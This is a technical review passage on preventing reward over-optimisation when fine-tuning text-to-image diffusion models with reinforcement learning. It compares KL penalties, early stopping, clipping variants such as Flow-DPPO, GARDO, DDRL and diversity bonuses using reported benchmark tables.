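Gao, Schulman and Hilton suggested that the KL penalty in their language-model experiments had much the same effect as stopping training early. Black and colleagues used no penalty and chose the stopping point by hand. If the two approaches were equivalent, skipping the penalty would save computation.

Early stopping and the penalty are equivalent in one idealised case. After k perfect rounds of reward-weighted regression, the model's distribution is proportional to the pretrained distribution times exp(kβr). Stopping there gives the same model as training to the end with a penalty of λ = 1/(kβ). With β = 1, one round gives the λ = 1 column of the table and four rounds give the λ = 0.25 column.

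A real network also changes in ways that don't increase the reward. For example, an update that improves counting may blur the background. If GenEval's checks of objects and positions don't detect the blur, nothing in a run without a KL penalty corrects it. A KL penalty pulls the model back towards sharp backgrounds even when sharpness doesn't affect the reward.

Liu and colleagues trained Flow-GRPO models with and without the penalty and reached nearly the same reward both ways. They measured image quality on DrawBench:

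| Training reward | KL penalty | Final training reward | DeQA | ImageReward | LAION aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 4.07 | 0.87 | 5.39 |
| GenEval | no | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 4.93 |
| GenEval | yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 5.25 |
| Text accuracy | no | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 5.13 |
| Text accuracy | yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 5.32 |
| PickScore | no | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 6.15 |
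| PickScore | yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 5.92 |

The two GenEval models have the same score, but DeQA fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without the KL penalty and only to 4.01 with it. Liu and colleagues conclude from this and from their learning curves that the penalty isn't equivalent to stopping training early.

The final scores alone don't rule out another explanation. The unpenalised run may have reached 0.95 early and then kept deteriorating while its reward had little room to rise. Comparing the two models when each first reaches 0.95 would test this directly.

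He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, provide a comparison at two points in training. They used DiffusionNFT on GenEval and measured image quality with HPSv3, which gave the original images 9.70:

| DiffusionNFT run | GenEval | HPSv3 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, 400 steps | 0.94 | 5.66 | 0.62 |
| KL penalty, 400 steps | 0.72 | 11.51 | 1.14 |
| KL penalty, 1,200 steps | 0.90 | 10.04 | 0.89 |

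At similar GenEval scores, 0.90 and 0.94, the penalised model had much better images by these measures, which supports Liu and colleagues. But both quality scores fell as the penalised run continued, so the penalty had also postponed some of the damage. (Four of the GARDO researchers also worked on Flow-GRPO, so this isn't an independent check.)

In *Explicit Critic Guidance*, a penalty only delayed exploitation, which fits the early-stopping view better. The difference may come from the rewards. The penalty matters most when the reward doesn't measure image quality, as with GenEval and text accuracy. With PickScore, the quality scores barely depended on the penalty. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because PickScore overlaps with their evaluation measures.

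The PickScore model did lose its variety without the penalty, though. Example images from Liu and colleagues show that its outputs converged on one style, and different random seeds gave nearly the same picture. With the penalty, the images remained varied. He and colleagues measured variety as the average distance between embeddings of images for the same prompt, using a vision model called DINOv3. After training on GenEval, this distance fell from 21.84 to 15.91 without a penalty and only to 21.73 with one.

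Even with the penalty, Flow-GRPO occasionally exploited the reward on certain prompts.

### What the penalty costs

The main drawback of the penalty is slower training. In He and colleagues' experiments with Flow-GRPO's model, 2,000 training steps raised GenEval to 0.94 without a penalty and to 0.81 with a penalty of λ = 0.01. On the text task, 600 steps gave an accuracy of 0.92 without the penalty and 0.86 with it. Liu and colleagues reached 0.95 on GenEval with a stronger penalty of λ = 0.04, but they had to train for much longer.

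A fixed penalty can also make it harder for a model to learn skills that it lacked after pretraining. He and colleagues trained models to draw one to nine objects and then asked them for ten. The pretrained model succeeded 1% of the time. After 2,000 steps, the success rate was 9% with λ = 0.04, 27% with λ = 0.01 and 28% without a penalty. The weaker penalty barely affected this new skill, but it lowered accuracy on one to nine objects from 0.77 to 0.56.

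These results also show that λ is hard to choose, because too small a value allows exploitation and too large a value prevents much of the learning. Liu and colleagues tuned λ to keep the divergence small and nearly constant, and arrived at 0.04 for the GenEval and text rewards and 0.01 for PickScore. The right value also depends on the reward's scale, since multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the optimum as dividing λ by ten.

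### A penalty that treats all noise levels alike

The KL penalty protects some denoising steps much more than others. With Flow-GRPO's noise schedule, the divergence of one step works out as

(h/2) · (a/2 + 1/a)² · ((1 − t)/t) · ‖v_θ − v_pre‖².

The factor (1 − t)/t is 9 at t = 0.1 and 1/9 at t = 0.9, so the penalty for the same change in predicted velocity is 81 times as large near the end of sampling as near the beginning. Because the early steps determine the layout, the penalty protects the layout least.

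Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *UniGRPO*, remove these weights and penalise ‖v_θ − v_pre‖² equally at every noise level. They trained Bagel, a model that writes out a plan in words before generating an image, and compared three versions:

- Without a penalty, the reward on held-out prompts rose and then fell, and the images developed unnatural, oversaturated textures.
- With the usual KL penalty, grid-like artefacts appeared by step 250, so they ended the run. The training reward had dropped considerably, which they take as evidence that λ was already large enough.
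- With the velocity penalty, training stayed stable and the textures remained realistic.

The new penalty takes no more compute than the old one. But the comparison covers only one model, and the evidence for better images is a set of examples, not a count of artefacts. The lead author also worked on Flow-GRPO, so this isn't an independent test. It also isn't clear that equal weights are best. Increasing the weight on early steps further could protect the layout, while decreasing it could let the model learn new arrangements of objects.

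### Limiting each update

PPO's clipping should stop any batch of images from changing the model too much, but the importance ratio makes the limits uneven. When the mean shifts by δ, the log ratio is ε·δ − ‖δ‖²/2. This is negative on average, so most ratios fall below 1.

In the earlier Stable Diffusion example with a shift of 0.01σ, about 26% of steps fall below the lower clipping limit, but only 3% exceed the upper one, if the program averages the log-probabilities. The lower limit applies to images with negative advantages and the upper one to images with positive advantages. Clipping would therefore often stop the model from moving away from poor images, but rarely stop it from moving too far towards images that the reward favours. (The calculation ignores the tendency of updates to raise the ratios of good images and lower those of bad ones.)

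GRPO-Guard, a method from 2025, removes this imbalance by adding the missing ‖δ‖²/2 back to the log ratio. It then multiplies the result by s_t, the standard deviation of the noise at that step:

log ρ̃_t = s_t · (log ρ_t + ‖δ‖²/2) = s_t · ε·δ.

The new log ratio averages zero. With centring alone, 10% of steps in the example would fall beyond each limit. Multiplying by s_t also makes the spread depend on the actual shift in the mean instead of the shift relative to the noise, so one clip range suits both noisy and nearly clean images.

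Ping, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Flow-DPPO* that even a centred ratio is a poor measure of how far the model has moved, because it still depends on ε, the noise the sampler drew. Two steps with the same change in the mean can therefore fall on opposite sides of the clipping limit.

The exact KL divergence, ‖δ‖²/2, doesn't have this problem because it depends only on the old and new means, which the program already computes. Flow-DPPO drops a step from the gradient when the divergence exceeds a threshold and the update would push the step further from the old model. An update pushes it further when the advantage is positive and the ratio is above 1, or the advantage is negative and the ratio is below 1. Flow-DPPO always keeps updates that bring the model back. When Ping and colleagues removed this exception and dropped every step over the threshold, training collapsed because too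 few samples were left to pull the model back.

They compared the methods on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and a 9-billion-parameter version of FLUX.2, training on several rewards at once. GenEval2 is the successor to GenEval. The drift is the KL divergence from the pretrained model, multiplied by 1,000:

| Model and measure | Flow-GRPO | GRPO-Guard | Flow-DPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, GenEval2 | 39.9 | 47.8 | 48.1 |
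| Stable Diffusion 3.5, PickScore on other prompts | 22.07 | 22.32 | 22.58 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, drift | 3.81 | 3.33 | 2.49 |
| FLUX.2, GenEval2 | 46.8 | 49.0 | 57.7 |
| FLUX.2, PickScore on other prompts | 22.62 | 21.99 | 22.90 |
| FLUX.2, drift | 0.79 | 1.01 | 0.49 |

The two teams share no listed authors, so this is an outside test of GRPO-Guard, although the testers developed a competing method. GRPO-Guard raised GenEval2 scores on both models. But FLUX.2 drifted further from its pretrained version with GRPO-Guard than with Flow-GRPO, and its PickScore on other prompts was lower.

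The Flow-DPPO figures come from its own developers. Flow-DPPO did best on every measure in this table, but not in every setting. When FLUX.2 was trained on GenEval2 alone with a different sampler, it drifted more with Flow-DPPO (0.68) than with the version that uses ordinary clipping (0.24).

When Ping and colleagues trained on GenEval2 alone, preference scores on other prompts first rose and then fell with every method. They fell less with Flow-DPPO, so it reduced over-optimisation but didn't eliminate it. Flow-DPPO also kept improving when they trained on each batch twice, while the methods with ordinary clipping levelled off or got worse.

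Flow-DPPO needs no extra network predictions, but it does require choosing a threshold. Loosening the threshold to 0.00001 made training less stable and the final result worse, while tightening it to 0.0000001 slowed the start of training but gave a slightly better final result.

Neither method changes which model is best under the reward. In the three-outcome example without a KL penalty, the best model still produces only exploits, and many small updates can lead to it as surely as a few large ones. These methods can prevent damage from careless updates, but if the reward is consistently wrong, training still needs a limit on total drift, a different reward, or someone to stop the run.

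### Penalising only suspicious images

GARDO tries to avoid the drawbacks of a KL penalty by applying it only where the reward looks unreliable. For each image, it calculates the share of the batch that scores lower on the training reward. It then subtracts the average share that scores lower on two other measures, ImageReward and the LAION aesthetic predictor.

Suppose a picture of a shop sign beats 90% of the batch on text accuracy, but only 20% on predicted beauty and 30% on ImageReward. The difference between the first score and the average of the other two is 0.9 − 0.25 = 0.65, which suggests that the picture may have gained reward by getting worse in other respects. GARDO applies the penalty to the images with the largest differences. It starts with the top 10% and adjusts this share during training if the differences grow or shrink.

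The method also replaces the reference model with a copy of the current one when the divergence exceeds a threshold or after 100 updates, whichever comes first, so the penalty no longer pulls the model back to its original abilities. A third part of the method rewards variety.

He and colleagues report these results after 2,000 steps of training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval:

| Method | GenEval | HPSv3 | ImageReward | Diversity |
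|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 0.83 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 0.73 | 15.60 |
| KL penalty on every image | 0.81 | 10.17 | 0.97 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the variety part | 0.95 | 8.61 | 0.90 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 0.95 | 24.95 |

GARDO's advantage is a better trade-off between learning speed and image quality. It learned as fast as the run without a penalty and avoided most of that run's loss in quality. It also drew ten objects correctly 38% of the time, compared with 28% without a penalty. But its HPSv3 score was below the original model's, whereas the ordinary penalty raised that score.

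Two of the measures favour GARDO because they aren't independent of its training. GARDO uses ImageReward to help select which images to penalise, and it rewards variety using the same DINOv3 embeddings as the diversity score. It doesn't use HPSv3 in training, so the HPSv3 result is the strongest evidence here.

The method needs additional reward models, which He and colleagues call its main limitation, particularly for video. It also can't detect an error that all the scores share. For example, an image with the structural flaws that the LAION predictor tends to score highly could win on all three scores, and the method would not penalise it.

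Resetting the reference model during training can increase exploitation even when λ stays the same. In the three-outcome example, training to the optimum at λ = 1 four times, and resetting the reference to the current model between rounds, gives exactly the same distribution as training once to the optimum at λ = 0.25. The exploit then makes up 96% of the images. GARDO relies on its choice of suspicious images to prevent this, but a reset can make an exploit part of the new reference before GARDO detects it.

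### Using real images as the anchor

Data-regularised diffusion reinforcement learning (DDRL) keeps the model close to a collection of real images instead of to the pretrained model. It combines reward training with the ordinary denoising loss on those images. Minimising the denoising loss approximately minimises KL(p_data ‖ p_θ), where the model being trained is the second argument rather than the first, as in the usual penalty KL(p_θ ‖ p_pretrained).

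An ordinary KL penalty depends on the pretrained network's predictions for images from the current model. Once those images no longer resemble the pretrained network's training data, those predictions may be unreliable. DDRL instead computes its penalty on real images with added noise, for which the correct target is known.

The reversed divergence also preserves variety better, because it becomes very large if the model almost never produces something common in the data. Suppose real images had the shares 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 from the earlier table. Maximising expected reward minus the reversed penalty at λ = 0.25 would leave 8.6% ordinary images, compared with 0.2% under the usual penalty.

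The reversed penalty gives less protection against kinds of image that are absent from the data. It penalizes the model for making the kinds in the data too rare, but not directly for adding new ones. If the data contain 75% ordinary images, 25% better ones and no exploits, the best model under this objective at λ = 1 still produces 37.5% exploits. The usual penalty would keep exploits at zero if the pretrained model never produced any. The 37.5% figure applies to the simple objective, and transforming the reward before training would change it.

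DDRL needs a suitable collection of images and extra training on it. The images matter more than they would with an ordinary penalty because they determine what the model keeps. For example, a collection of polished advertising photographs would preserve that style.

### Correcting the learning process

Temporal Diffusion Policy Optimization (TDPO), a 2024 method, is based on the premise that two biases in training cause over-optimisation. One comes from rewarding only the finished image, although the model produces it in many steps. To address this, TDPO trains a critic, a network that estimates rewards for the noisy intermediate images, and uses these estimates to update the model at each step.

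The second is primacy bias, a network's tendency to rely too heavily on what it learned early in training. To counter it, TDPO regularly resets the most active neurons in the critic, so the critic must relearn their function from newer images. The critic takes additional memory and computation, and its estimates can introduce errors.

Later results make the first explanation less convincing, since DenseGRPO rewards each step but scored lower than Flow-GRPO on DeQA. More precise credit for each step doesn't help when the reward ignores image quality. This result doesn't test the second explanation, because DenseGRPO has no learned critic to reset.

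### Rewarding variety

A diversity bonus rewards variety directly, while a KL penalty preserves it only indirectly, by keeping the model near one that already has it. The simplest kind of bonus increases the reward of any image that differs from the others in its group. But the designer has to balance the bonus against the original reward, and a broken image may get a large bonus just because it looks strange.

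GARDO instead multiplies an image's advantage by its distance from the most similar image in the group, but only if the advantage is positive, so an image with a below-average reward gains nothing from being unusual. If two images both have an advantage of 1, and their distances are 0.02 and 0.20, the more distinctive one counts ten times as much.

Adding this part raised the diversity score on GenEval from 19.98 to 24.95, above the original model's 21.84. The effect was smaller with DiffusionNFT, where the complete GARDO method scored 14.57, compared with 11.78 without any penalty. That was still a third below the original model.

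The multiplication also shrinks the positive advantages, because distances between similar images are usually well below 1, but leaves the negative ones unchanged. Unless the program rescales the advantages, the model learns mostly from images that scored below average. He et al. don't separate this effect from the effect of favouring distinctive images.

A simpler change is to stop dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation. In the earlier example of photographs and drawings with nearly equal scores, the advantages would then be −0.005 and 0.005 instead of −1 and 1. He and colleagues found that this change alone slightly reduced exploitation and barely lowered the reward. On the text task, HPSv3 rose from 8.11 to 8.32 and the diversity score from 18.15 to 19.37, while accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.92. Both quality and variety remained below those of the original model.

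Pref-GRPO addresses the same problem by comparing images in pairs and using each image's share of wins as its reward. This requires a model that can judge pairs, and a group of 24 images contains 276 pairs. The method also doesn't remove a consistent bias in the judge. If the judge prefers every drawing to every photograph, even slightly, the drawings win every comparison with a photograph.
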